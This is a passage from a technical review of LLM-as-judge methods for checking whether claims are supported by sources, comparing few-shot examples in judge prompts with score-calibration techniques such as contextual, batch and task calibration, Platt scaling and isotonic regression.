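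Strictness is harder to separate from real improvement, because a change of threshold can raise balanced accuracy by itself. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 50% of unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. With examples it accepts 80% and rejects 79%, and balanced accuracy rises to 79.5%. To check whether the judge has become better at telling the two kinds of claim apart, a researcher can calculate

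separation = z(TPR) + z(TNR),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. The separation is 1.64 + 0 = 1.64 without examples and 0.84 + 0.81 = 1.65 with them, so only the threshold has moved.

Separation is the measure called d′ in signal detection theory. It assumes that the judge has an internal score for each claim, and that the scores of supported and unsupported claims form two normal curves of equal width. Separation is the distance between the centres of these curves, in standard deviations, and does not depend on the threshold. Real judges fit these assumptions only roughly, so small differences in separation mean little.

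### FaithJudge and its nine annotated summaries

The largest gains come from FaithJudge, which Tamber, Bao and colleagues developed for a public ranking of language models (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, 2025). Many models summarise the same articles, and a judge decides whether each summary contains anything the article doesn't support. FaithJudge's prompt includes other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The marks include a label and a reference to the relevant part of the article.

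The main test uses *FaithBench*, a dataset that Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built from summaries that are hard to judge. They ran five automatic detectors on summaries by ten models and kept articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, then marked unsupported passages. "Unwanted" passages contradict the article or add something that is neither in it nor true. "Benign" passages add something absent from the article but backed by general knowledge or common sense, and "questionable" ones are open to dispute. Annotators worked alone and then discussed their disagreements, after which Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for summaries labelled either unwanted or fully consistent, and lower when the other two labels were included.

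Tamber and colleagues used 75 of these articles, with 750 summaries in total. For each summary, the judge saw the other nine summaries of the same article with their annotations. The main comparison leaves out the 151 summaries whose worst label was benign or questionable. The next table compares each judge's best result from three zero-shot prompts with its FaithJudge result. The balanced accuracies and the rates for o3-mini-high with examples come directly from the published data. The other rates are estimates based on balanced accuracy, macro F1 and the number of summaries with each label, assuming that every summary received a verdict.

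| Judge | Balanced accuracy, no examples | TPR / TNR | Balanced accuracy, nine examples | TPR / TNR | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8 | 94 / 44 | 84.0 | 87 / 81 | 1.4 → 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 95 / 37 | 79.5 | 65 / 94 | 1.3 → 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 66.6 | 92 / 41 | 77.5 | 69 / 86 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 64.3 | 86 / 43 | 73.2 | 66 / 80 | 0.9 → 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 57.9 | 78 / 38 | 71.9 | 88 / 56 | 0.5 → 1.3 |
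| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.9 | 93 / 29 | 60.8 | under 50 / over 75 | 0.9 → 0.6–0.8 |

o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, accepted 176 of the 203 consistent summaries (86.7%) and rejected 322 of the 396 with unwanted content (81.3%). Its 84.0% is the average of these two rates.

Examples improved this judge's threshold and helped it separate good summaries from bad ones. Without them, it accepted almost all of the good summaries but also more than half of the bad ones. If the normal-curve assumption holds, the best possible threshold would have raised its balanced accuracy from 68.8% to about 75% without examples, and the remaining 9 points of improvement came from better separation.

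Llama-3.1 8B became much stricter but no better at telling good summaries from bad ones. The examples caused it to reject more than half of the good summaries, but its balanced accuracy didn't change, so the effect doesn't show in that score. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the slightly smaller Qwen-2.5 7B improved on both kinds of summary.

Tamber and colleagues also varied the number of examples. With more examples, o3-mini-high caught many more of the bad summaries and accepted slightly fewer of the good ones. Every added example came from the same article, so it gave the judge more information about both the article and the criterion, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

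### What the gain means for a benchmark score

Labelled examples improved both judges, but their support rates were still wrong. In this test, 34% of the summaries were consistent. Given the same examples, o3-mini-high accepted too many (42%) and GPT-4o too few (about 26%).

The score also depends on how benign and questionable summaries are counted, and the main comparison leaves them out. Benign additions are unsupported under the definition used here because the article doesn't contain them, but FaithJudge accepted 50 of the 84 summaries whose worst label was benign. If benign and questionable summaries count as unsupported, FaithJudge rejects 72% of unsupported summaries instead of 81%, and its balanced accuracy is 79%.

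The judge also had trouble using "benign" as a separate label. When Tamber and colleagues asked for three labels, it correctly labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries, although its examples showed how people had used the label. Bao and colleagues found that the annotators often disagreed about such cases, so the examples may not have contained a consistent rule to learn.

FaithJudge's ranking of the ten summarising models was still much closer to the human ranking than the existing one, which relied on a small trained detector. When all three kinds of unsupported content counted, FaithJudge reversed the human order of six of the 45 pairs of models, while the existing ranking reversed 16.

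### Would examples from other articles work?

FaithJudge's examples contain a lot of information about the article itself. Some articles were written to trick models, for instance by combining facts about two people who share a profession. If several of the nine example summaries treat the two as one person and the annotators have marked this as an error, the judge can check for the same error in the tenth. The tenth may even repeat the mistake in almost the same words, in which case the judge can detect it by comparing summaries and hardly needs to read the article.

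This is a legitimate advantage for a ranking, because the articles stay the same as new models arrive. One round of annotation can therefore be reused for a long time, although it may help less if new models make different mistakes. A user who checks new documents every day doesn't have this advantage, because nobody has annotated anything about those documents.

Tamber and colleagues didn't test examples from other articles, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain with them. The gain on FaithBench may also be unusually large, since Bao and colleagues chose articles on which existing detectors, including GPT-4o, had trouble. On RAGTruth, which wasn't selected this way, o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy rose from 80.3% to 84.9% for summaries, from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions, and from 75.1% to 85.1% for descriptions of businesses written from structured data. The RAGTruth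 examples also shared a source with the text being judged.

Seo and colleagues, whose study of wrong labels came up earlier, provide the best evidence on unrelated examples. They wrote one set of nine examples, three each of supported, unsupported and contradicted claims, and used it for every claim from their 14 datasets. The examples came from other data and included worked reasoning, so a judge could also learn a way of checking claims. They repeated the test with four more sets made the same way. The table gives macro F1 after they corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous claims.

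| Judge | No examples | Nine examples | Range over four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.4–87.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.3–85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 83.5–84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.4–75.1 |

All but one of the 12 general-purpose models improved with labelled examples in the prompt, and the choice of examples made little difference. The best result, 88.7, came from o1 with examples. But the zero-shot instructions came from an earlier project and the researchers wrote the few-shot prompt themselves, so some of the improvement may be due to other differences between the prompts.

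On RAGTruth claims, the unrelated examples raised macro F1 by 6 to 15 points for three Llama models. This suggests that much of FaithJudge's gain on the same dataset might not depend on having examples from the same source. The comparison is rough because the judges and metrics differ, and Seo and colleagues had only 93 RAGTruth claims.

Unrelated examples helped least when they looked different from the evidence being judged. With examples, o1's score rose from 85.4 to 90.9 on the LLM-AggreFact claims and from 84.6 to 87.9 on claims that require combining facts from several documents. Its score fell from 81.9 to 78.5 on CoverBench, where the evidence includes complex tables and structured data. The researchers included some tables in their examples but think CoverBench's formats are too varied for nine examples to cover.

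### Stricter judges in the same study

Much of the improvement Seo and colleagues found may also come from a change of threshold. Of the 159 claims they considered ambiguous, GPT-4o accepted 85% without examples and 62% with them. For o1, the share fell from 86% to 60%, and it fell for all 11 models with published figures.

Part of this fall may be an artefact of how the claims were selected. A zero-shot judge had disputed the original label of each one, usually by accepting a claim the annotator had rejected, and almost any change to the prompt would reverse some of these unusual verdicts. But a shift towards rejecting claims would also explain which models benefited from examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already the strictest model, accepting only 56% of the ambiguous claims without examples. Examples reduced this to 39%, and its macro F1 on the LLM-AggreFact claims fell from 88.1 to 86.2,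 while every other model's rose.

Macro F1 can't show whether labelled examples change how well a judge separates supported from unsupported claims, because it rises whenever a lenient judge moves towards a better threshold. Seo and colleagues don't report the separate error rates needed to calculate separation.

### Examples after a written rubric

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) added labelled examples to a judge prompt that also contained detailed written guidance. The benchmark tests models that answer questions about recordings of music, speech and other sounds. The questions invite the models to make things up, for example by asking how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, can't hear the clip and relies on a written description or transcript.

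The researchers built the judge in stages and measured its agreement with human labels after each one. They started with a basic prompt, then added a rubric for each question, six human-labelled examples, web search and finally a revised prompt. Each rubric defines what does and doesn't count as invention for its question. If a clip contains only a piano and the question is about violin technique, the rubric might accept both "there is no violin" and "I can't tell", but reject any description of violin playing.

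The rubric improved agreement the most. The examples and the revised prompt each added a clear further improvement, while web search changed little. The finished judge agreed with people on 90.1% of answers (kappa 0.797), and people agreed with each other on about 94% (kappa about 0.88).

The six examples, three accepted answers and three rejected ones, were the same for every question of a given type. They couldn't contain facts about the clip being judged, so they must have helped by showing the judge the criterion, how strictly to apply it, or the format. But the rubric gave the judge guidance specific to each question, much as FaithJudge's examples do for each article. If the rubric and FaithJudge's examples work for the same reason, a written note about the mistakes a judge is likely to make with a source might replace some of the annotated examples.

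The criterion in this benchmark is also difficult to guess. For questions about general knowledge, an answer still passes if the model misheard the clip, because the judge checks only for invented facts about the world. A guess passes if the model labels it as one, but a description of what a nonexistent book contains fails even with a disclaimer. A judge without guidance would probably apply a more ordinary standard, so rubrics and examples can help more here.

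The study probably overstates how often the judge would agree with people on new answers, for two reasons. Soi and colleagues revised the rubrics and prompts by looking at disagreements in a set of human-labelled answers, took the six examples from that set, and then measured agreement on the same set. The annotation tool also showed the rubric to the human annotators, so they and the judge may have agreed partly because they had read the same rubric, which would exaggerate the rubric's benefit in particular. The experiment also doesn't show how much the examples would have helped alone, because they were added after the rubric.

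### A fitted mapping instead of examples

Examples had much less effect in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025). Three models from 2023 and 2024 rated texts on 29 tasks, such as judging the fluency of summaries and the quality of translations. Adding one example for each possible rating changed average agreement with people by +0.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Sonnet, +1.1 for Mixtral 8x7B and −1.4 for Llama-3 70B. Agreement on some tasks rose or fell by much more than these averages.

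The task closest to judging support asks whether a summary is consistent with its source. On this task, adding labelled examples reduced accuracy from 84% to 75% for Claude, from 69% to 37% for Llama and from 69% to 12% for Mixtral. This may be because the prompt gave one example of each rating, although people gave most summaries the same high rating. The researchers themselves suggest that the longer prompts may have made the instructions harder to follow.

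Their alternative leaves the prompt alone and converts the judge's ratings afterwards. Each judge rating and each human rating becomes a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the chosen category. If *Z* contains the judge's rows and *Y* the human ones, the method calculates

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY,

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a tiny constant (0.000001) that prevents division by zero. This looks complicated, but with rows of this kind it reduces to counting. The entry of *W* for judge rating *j* and human rating *k* is

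(items with judge rating j and human rating k) ÷ (items with judge rating j + λ).

The method then replaces each judge rating with the rating people most often gave to the training items that the judge rated that way. For example, if the judge gave a 4 to 20 training items, and people gave 13 of these a 5 and the other 7 a 4, the method changes every later 4 from the judge to a 5.

The mapping used up to 100 labelled items per task, far more than the prompts contained. It raised agreement by an average of 117% for Claude, 143% for Mixtral and 167% for Llama, relative to each model's starting level. On the consistency task, accuracy rose to between 78% and 85%. The mapping also improved agreement on most tasks when combined with examples in the prompt.

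These percentages overstate what a user would gain. Claude's agreement with people on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 79.7%, a relative increase of nearly 1,700%. This and a similar jump on one medical task account for almost nine tenths of Claude's average. After the mapping, all three models had nearly the same accuracy on fluency, between 79.7% and 80.2%. This could happen if most of the human ratings were the same and the mapping had turned almost every judge rating into that one. The mapping would then match the human ratings most of the time but no longer distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

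The problem is even greater for a yes/no judge of support, because a mapping with two inputs and two outputs can only keep the verdicts, reverse them or give the same answer every time. On ExpertQA, the decision model Reader A rejects about 24 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones out of every 100. Most of its rejections are wrong, so the mapping would turn every rejection into an acceptance. Accuracy would rise from 66% to 80%, but the judge would no longer catch any unsupported claims. The method is more useful if the judge gives a finer rating, such as 1 to 5, because the mapping can then set which ratings count as "supported".

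Van den Burg and colleagues show that a judge's errors can come from how it uses the rating scale rather than from misunderstanding the task. On the medical task, a nurse had labelled many questions "not medical" that the models tended to call "non-serious". The mapping corrected most of this with one or two labelled items per category. With an example of each label in the prompt, the models' accuracy was still 12% or below.

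### Matching averages without matching verdicts

A judge that sees labelled examples can give nearly the right average rating while disagreeing with people about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4 rated the grounding of a student-advice chatbot's answers after seeing three examples, one each with high, middle and low ratings. Its average rating almost matched the human average, but its kappa with the human ratings was 0.40, compared with an average kappa of 0.87 among the three human raters.

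The judge and the human consensus gave the same rating to 28 of the 39 answers. The judge rated some of the other 11 higher and some lower, and the differences almost cancelled out, so the average was calibrated, in the terms used earlier, even though the verdicts were not reliable. A different set of answers could have more errors in one direction, and the average would then be wrong too.

*Unjamming Deferrals* didn't test the judge without the examples, so it can't show whether they caused the close average. Judges given the same examples can still differ in strictness. When three judges used the same rubric and examples to rate the weakest of seven chatbots, their combined ratings for grounding and correctness were 1.17 from GPT-5.4, 0.96 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.83 from Qwen3.5. All three put that chatbot last and ranked the others similarly.

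### When examples improve separation

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of examples mainly changing strictness, though on a related task. It had four models judge whether chatbot answers respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The judges first worked from detailed instructions. The researchers then added two acceptable and two unacceptable answers to the same prompt, including a borderline case of each kind, and removed these four from the test. Only the examples changed, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one by Seo and colleagues. The percentages and separations below are calculated from the published counts of each judge's verdicts.

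| Judge | Acceptable answers accepted | Unacceptable answers rejected | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% → 90% | 90% → 88% | 2.5 → 2.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93% → 94% | 79% → 77% | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% → 94% | 82% → 81% | 2.3 → 2.4 |
| Fanar | 99% → 97% | 26% → 45% | 1.7 → 1.8 |

With labelled examples, the balanced accuracy of Fanar, a model from Qatar, rose from 62% to 71%, but its separation barely changed. Fanar had been accepting almost everything, so becoming stricter was enough to improve its score. Its figures are less certain than the others because it refused to judge about a third of the answers. The other three judges became slightly more lenient. Raad and colleagues also conclude that the examples mostly changed where judges drew the line.

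They found the same thing on 711 answers that people had called "partially aligned", which the judges had to accept or reject. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini rejected 62% of these and Fanar accepted 91%. Examples brought these two judges closer together, but the four judges stayed in the same order from strictest to most lenient. A few examples could reduce a judge's usual strictness or leniency without removing it.

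These judges had probably learned the Declaration in training, and the instructions named its main principles, so four more examples could add little. FaithJudge's examples pointed out errors in the article under review, and separation improved for five of the six judges. MISHAP-Bench falls between these cases because its examples were general but illustrated an unusual criterion. These results suggest that examples improve separation when they contain relevant information that the judge couldn't get from its instructions or training. The evidence is strongest for facts about the source, followed by conventions that annotators apply but the instructions leave out. The judge must also be able to use the information, which Llama-3.1 8B evidently couldn't.

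Examples that give the judge no new information can still change its threshold, and whether this helps depends on where the threshold was before. Becoming stricter improves a lenient judge such as Fanar but can make an already strict one such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet worse. Overall accuracy or agreement won't show which has happened. To find out, a user can run the judge with and without the examples on labelled claims that appear in neither prompt, and compare TPR and TNR separately across the two runs. Those claims should come from documents that the examples don't cover, unless the judge will always work with the same documents.

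## Adjusting a judge's scores without retraining it

Labelled examples in a prompt often do little more than make a judge stricter or more lenient. A user can get the same effect by adjusting the scores instead of the prompt. Some adjustments need no human labels, because they estimate a judge's bias from its answers to empty or unlabelled inputs. Others fit a formula to labelled claims. Almost all of them preserve the ranking of claims by score, so they can correct a threshold or a probability but can't make the judge better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

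### Measuring bias with an empty input

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early adjustment for GPT-3, whose answers depended heavily on how the prompt presented its labelled examples. When a small version of GPT-3 classified film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy could range from 54% to 93% depending on the order of the examples.

The researchers traced this instability to three biases. GPT-3 favoured the most common label among the examples, and it favoured labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it answered "negative" almost 90% of the time. It also favoured words common in ordinary text. On a dataset where each topic was equally common, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

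Together, these biases usually shifted all the scores in the same direction. With one prompt, raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. Finding that threshold required labelled data, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a way to estimate the shift without any. They replaced the review with "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative and should score 50%. GPT-3 gave it a 61.8% chance of being positive. Their method, contextual calibration, divides the probability of each answer by the probability that answer gets for "N/A", and picks the answer with the larger result.

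Suppose a support judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when the document and claim are both empty, and 0.8 for a real claim. After rescaling so that the two answers add up to 1, the corrected probability of "yes" is

(0.8 ÷ 0.7) ÷ (0.8 ÷ 0.7 + 0.2 ÷ 0.3) = 1.14 ÷ 1.81 = 0.63.

The judge still accepts this claim, but it would reject one with a score of 0.65, which the correction lowers to 0.44. With only two possible answers, the method has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Zhao and colleagues compare it to zeroing a weighing scale and distinguish it from statistical calibration. The procedure does not check whether 63% of claims with a corrected score of 0.63 are supported.

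Contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0% to 85.9% with four examples in the prompt. It helped much less on RTE, a dataset for testing whether one text entails another. The same model improved from 58.7% to 60.4% with four examples and didn't improve without examples. A smaller GPT-3 model improved from 44.0% to 54.5%, which is still little better than guessing.

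### Using the average score as the baseline

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) suggests why the empty input works badly when the model has to compare two texts. If both slots contain "N/A", the texts are identical, and a model may reasonably score one as entailing the other. The score for the empty input then reflects this match as well as the model's bias. Random words aren't a reliable replacement, because accidental connections between them may also affect the score.

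Batch calibration divides the probability of each answer by its average probability over a batch of real, unlabelled items. With two possible answers, a claim then passes if its score is above the batch average. About ten items were enough to estimate the average probabilities well with PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023.

Batch calibration is risky for a factuality benchmark, because a high average score may mean that the judge is lenient or that most of the claims are supported. Suppose a system writes 100 supported claims, and the judge gives them scores spread evenly from 0.90 to 0.99. Batch calibration sets the threshold near 0.95 and rejects about half of them. Applying the method to each system separately could remove much of the real difference between good and bad systems. The method is safer when the batch has similar numbers of supported and unsupported claims, as many entailment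 datasets do.

### Using the document alone and the claim alone

In *Task Calibration*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) address a different bias, in which the model bases its answer on only the premise or only the hypothesis (in a support judgment, the document or the claim). They found that when Mistral 7B misjudged items in a dataset of science sentences, it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when shown only the hypothesis.

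Task calibration runs the model three times, with both texts, with only the premise and with only the hypothesis. For each possible answer it calculates

P(both) × ln(P(both)² ÷ (P(premise) × P(hypothesis))),

where each P is the probability of that answer given the texts in brackets. The answer with the highest result wins. Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 from the claim alone, 0.6 from the document alone and 0.7 from both. The result for "yes" is 0.7 × ln(0.49 ÷ 0.54) = −0.07, and the result for "no" is 0.3 × ln(0.09 ÷ 0.04) = 0.24. The verdict changes to "no", because the claim looked likelier before the judge saw the document.

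This adjustment uses new information about each claim, so unlike the others, it can change the order of the claims. The negative value shows that its results aren't probabilities, so it corrects verdicts but doesn't provide a calibrated score.

The table gives accuracy in percent on two entailment datasets. MNLI has three labels, while the task in QNLI is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The PaLM 2 models received one labelled example per class, and the other models received none.

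| Model | Dataset | No adjustment | Contextual | Batch | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | MNLI | 68.5 | 60.1 | 75.1 | – |
| PaLM 2-S | QNLI | 81.2 | 56.9 | 82.5 | – |
| PaLM 2-L | MNLI | 72.8 | 79.5 | 81.3 | – |
| PaLM 2-L | QNLI | 64.7 | 69.7 | 87.9 | – |
| Mistral 7B | MNLI | 66.4 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | QNLI | 74.8 | 75.8 | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | MNLI | 58.9 | 36.6 | 63.7 | 59.9 |
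| Phi-3-mini | QNLI | 72.7 | 71.4 | 74.8 | 78.5 |

Contextual calibration reduced accuracy in half of these cases, twice by more than 20 points. Batch calibration improved accuracy in every case, though by less than a point for Mistral. Task calibration also improved it in every case and beat the other methods on most of the 13 datasets in its study. Its largest gain, from 39.3% to 83.9% for Phi-3-mini, was on a dataset with only 56 test items.

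A calibration method can change many verdicts while raising accuracy only modestly. Li, Luo and colleagues report that task calibration corrected 61% of the wrong answers on QNLI. If that figure is for Phi-3-mini, whose answers they discuss, the method corrected about 17 answers in every 100. Accuracy rose by only 6 points, so the method would also have made about 11 correct answers in every 100 wrong.

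All these methods need token probabilities, which several commercial models don't provide. Task calibration also triples the number of calls. The tests used models from 2023 and 2024, and current judges may have less of this bias. Li, Luo and colleagues leave fact verification to future work, so their results are only indirect evidence about how these methods affect judges of whether evidence supports a claim.

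### Fitting a formula to human labels

With labelled claims, a user can measure how often claims with a given score are supported and adjust the scores to match. The table lists three standard methods. In it, *p* is the judge's score and z = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which for a yes/no judge equals the difference between its two logits. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) converts the adjusted z back into a probability.

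| Method | Adjusted score | What the labels determine |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z ÷ T) | One number, *T* |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | Two numbers, *a* and *b* |
| Isotonic regression | f(p), a step function that never falls | The position and height of every step |

Temperature scaling can't change a yes/no verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing *z* by a positive *T* doesn't change its sign. Platt scaling can change the verdict because it adds a constant *b*, which can change the sign. A score of 0.8 has a *z* of 1.39. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, Platt scaling turns this into −0.31, or a probability of 0.42. With these values, the judge accepts only claims whose original score was above 0.88.

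Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the curve except that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose a sample has ten claims at each of the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the supported shares are 10%, 50%, 30% and 90%. The fall from 50% to 30% breaks the rule, so the method merges those two groups and gives both the average, 40%. The new scores are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Subject to that rule, the procedure minimises the squared difference between the adjusted scores and the labels.

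Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the best choice for neural-network classifiers, and it's still a common default. It works when a model is overconfident in both directions, but not when the scores are all too high or all too low, as with the video judge that gave near-zero scores to claims that people mostly accepted.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) demonstrates this limit with eleven models that answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. If a model's confidence is always above 50%, no temperature can bring its average confidence below 50%. If its accuracy is below 50%, its expected calibration error (ECE) must then be at least 0.5 minus its accuracy. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of science questions correctly, so temperature scaling could not reduce its ECE below 0.245.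 Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

Despite the 0.030, the model's confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 51.6% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Platt scaling had apparently learned to give almost every answer a probability of about a quarter. Shen proves that any strictly increasing adjustment leaves the same trade-offs available between the number of answers a user accepts and the errors among them. None of these three methods will help a user accept fewer unsupported claims without rejecting more supported ones.

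### How many labels the methods need

More flexible adjustment methods usually need more labelled examples. Shen fitted each adjustment to 200 questions, which was enough for Platt scaling and isotonic regression to perform about equally well by ECE. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), which tested models' confidence in their own code changes on larger samples, also found little difference between those two methods. In that study, temperature scaling sometimes worsened ECE, by as much as 0.19.

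Isotonic regression is riskier with a small sample because some steps may depend on only a few labels. If the three highest-scoring claims in a sample are all supported, the method gives every later claim in that score range a probability of 1. Even a step based on 25 labels has a standard error of about 0.08 if the true share of supported claims is 80%.

It also maps different scores to the same value. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5, and in the worst cases to one, while Platt scaling kept them all. The user then has fewer thresholds to choose from. This matters most for judges that write out their scores, since they already use few values.

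Platt scaling can't directly use a written score of 0 or 100, because its *z* is infinite. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) limits scores to between 0.001 and 0.999 when calibrating panels of judges. It also uses beta calibration, σ(a ln p + b ln(1 − p) + c), which is the same as Platt scaling when b = −a. Beta calibration can correct high scores by a different amount from low ones, which is useful if, for example, a judge's rejections are much less reliable than its acceptances.

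The labelled claims used to fit the curve must be separate from those used to test it, and Guo and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution. If a user fits and tests the curve on the same claims, the test will show an improvement even if the curve fits only chance features of that sample.

### A separate curve for each judge and dataset

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested isotonic regression in LLM Jury-on-Demand, a system with ten model judges. For each text, the system predicts which judges are likely to agree with human experts and averages the scores of the most reliable ones. Some judges consistently rated higher or lower than people, so the researchers fitted an isotonic curve for each judge on each dataset, then retrained the reliability predictors on the adjusted scores.

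The effect on the whole jury was small. The jury's rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for groundedness, which is whether the source material backs up an answer, and fell from 0.49 to 0.46 for the completeness of summaries. Both changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the unadjusted system, so they aren't good evidence that the step helps or harms.

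The adjustment made some individual judges worse. On one set of summaries, it changed many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings from 5 to 4, and the judge's tau fell from 0.62 to 0.54. On RAGTruth, it left five of the ten judges with the same rating for every answer. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a tau of 0.32 before the adjustment, so its ratings had contained some information. Isotonic regression alone shouldn't merge all the levels of a judge whose ratings tend to rise with people's. The likely cause is that the researchers rounded the adjusted scores to whole numbers on a three-point scale. Keeping the decimals would probably have avoided much of this loss.

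A curve can also make a judge's average correct while hiding differences between systems. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 300 expert ratings of model-written diagnoses and 30 of hospital doctors' diagnoses to correct a jury of models that was stricter than the experts. The jury's average difference from the experts became zero, which the method guarantees on the data it was fitted to. But the correction raised every score toward the maximum of 5, so the scores moved closer together and the systems looked more alike.

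### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

Calibrated probabilities let a user choose a threshold by deciding how bad each kind of error is. Let *A* be the cost of accepting an unsupported claim and *R* the cost of rejecting a supported one, and assume that correct verdicts cost nothing. If a claim has probability *p* of being supported, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is the cheaper choice, or at least no more expensive, when

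(1 − p) × A ≤ p × R, which means p ≥ A ÷ (A + R).

If accepting an unsupported claim is as bad as rejecting a supported one, the threshold for accepting a claim is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. Only this ratio matters, as Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, so a hospital doesn't have to put a price on either error.

The rule can give the wrong verdict if the scores aren't calibrated. In the invented table of 100 claims from the start, the judge gave 20 claims a score of 0.7, but annotators found only 12 of them supported. If a wrong acceptance counts as 2 penalty points and a wrong rejection as 1, the threshold is 0.67. The raw scores are above it, so the judge accepts all 20 claims, and the 8 unsupported ones add 16 points. After recalibration the scores are 0.6, so the judge rejects all 20, and the 12 supported ones add 12 points.

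Users with enough labels can also test a range of thresholds and keep the one with the lowest total penalty for errors. SLDS-LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides, recommends this because a model's probabilities are never exactly right. It gives an example from credit scoring where the best threshold in the data was far from the theoretical value of 0.75. The labels used to choose the threshold can't also provide a fair estimate of its penalty, so users need a separate sample or repeated splits of the data.

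A cautious threshold can accept fewer claims than are supported, as a threshold of 0.8 did with the same table. Such a threshold may be right for deciding which claims to publish, but a benchmark that used it to report the share of accepted claims would understate the system's factuality.

### Why an adjustment may fail on another dataset

A curve fitted to a judge's scores and labels on one kind of material may not fit another. In Shen's study, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions that invite common misconceptions. Adjusting with these temperatures left a stated confidence of 95% at about 95% on the science questions but lowered it to 58% on the others. The model tended to state high confidence on both sets, but its accuracy was 88% on the science questions and 69% on the others.

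Thresholds failed in the same way. Shen chose a threshold for each of five models so that at most 20% of the accepted science answers were wrong. On the misconception questions, all five models exceeded this limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Fitting a new temperature for each set of questions reduced the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9. It didn't help Llama3.1-8B, because that model's confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. About half of the answers it accepted were still wrong.

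These models were rating their own answers, but similar changes affect a support judge. A new dataset may have longer documents, a different style of claim or annotators who are stricter about omissions. Even within one dataset, different kinds of claim can need different curves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the same reward model score can mean different things for coding questions and creative writing, so a single curve fits neither well. Separate curves would solve this, but each needs its own labels.

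The scores can also change when the system under test improves. According to the same survey, a curve fitted to a reward model's scores stops being valid as the model trained with that reward model gets better. A benchmark that keeps the same judge for years has a similar problem, because newer systems make fewer and subtler errors than the systems whose claims people labelled.

### Correcting for a different share of supported claims

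One kind of change can be corrected exactly. Suppose a researcher calibrated a judge on 500 supported and 500 unsupported claims. The judge gave a certain score to 200 of the supported claims (40%) and 50 of the unsupported ones (10%). The calibrated probability that a claim with that score is supported is 200 ÷ 250 = 0.8.

Now suppose only 200 of 1,000 new claims are supported. If the judge still gives the score to 40% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported ones, 80 claims of each kind receive it. The correct probability for that score is now 0.5, solely because the share of supported claims has changed.

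The general formula uses odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability *p*:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new support rate ÷ odds of the old support rate).

Here the old odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The odds of the support rate fall from 1 to 0.25, so the new odds are 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5. Elkan proves an equivalent formula. In terms of *z*, the correction subtracts 1.39 from every score. Contextual calibration and the *b* in Platt scaling also add or subtract a constant. Contextual calibration gets its constant from an empty input, Platt scaling from labelled claims, and this correction from known support rates.

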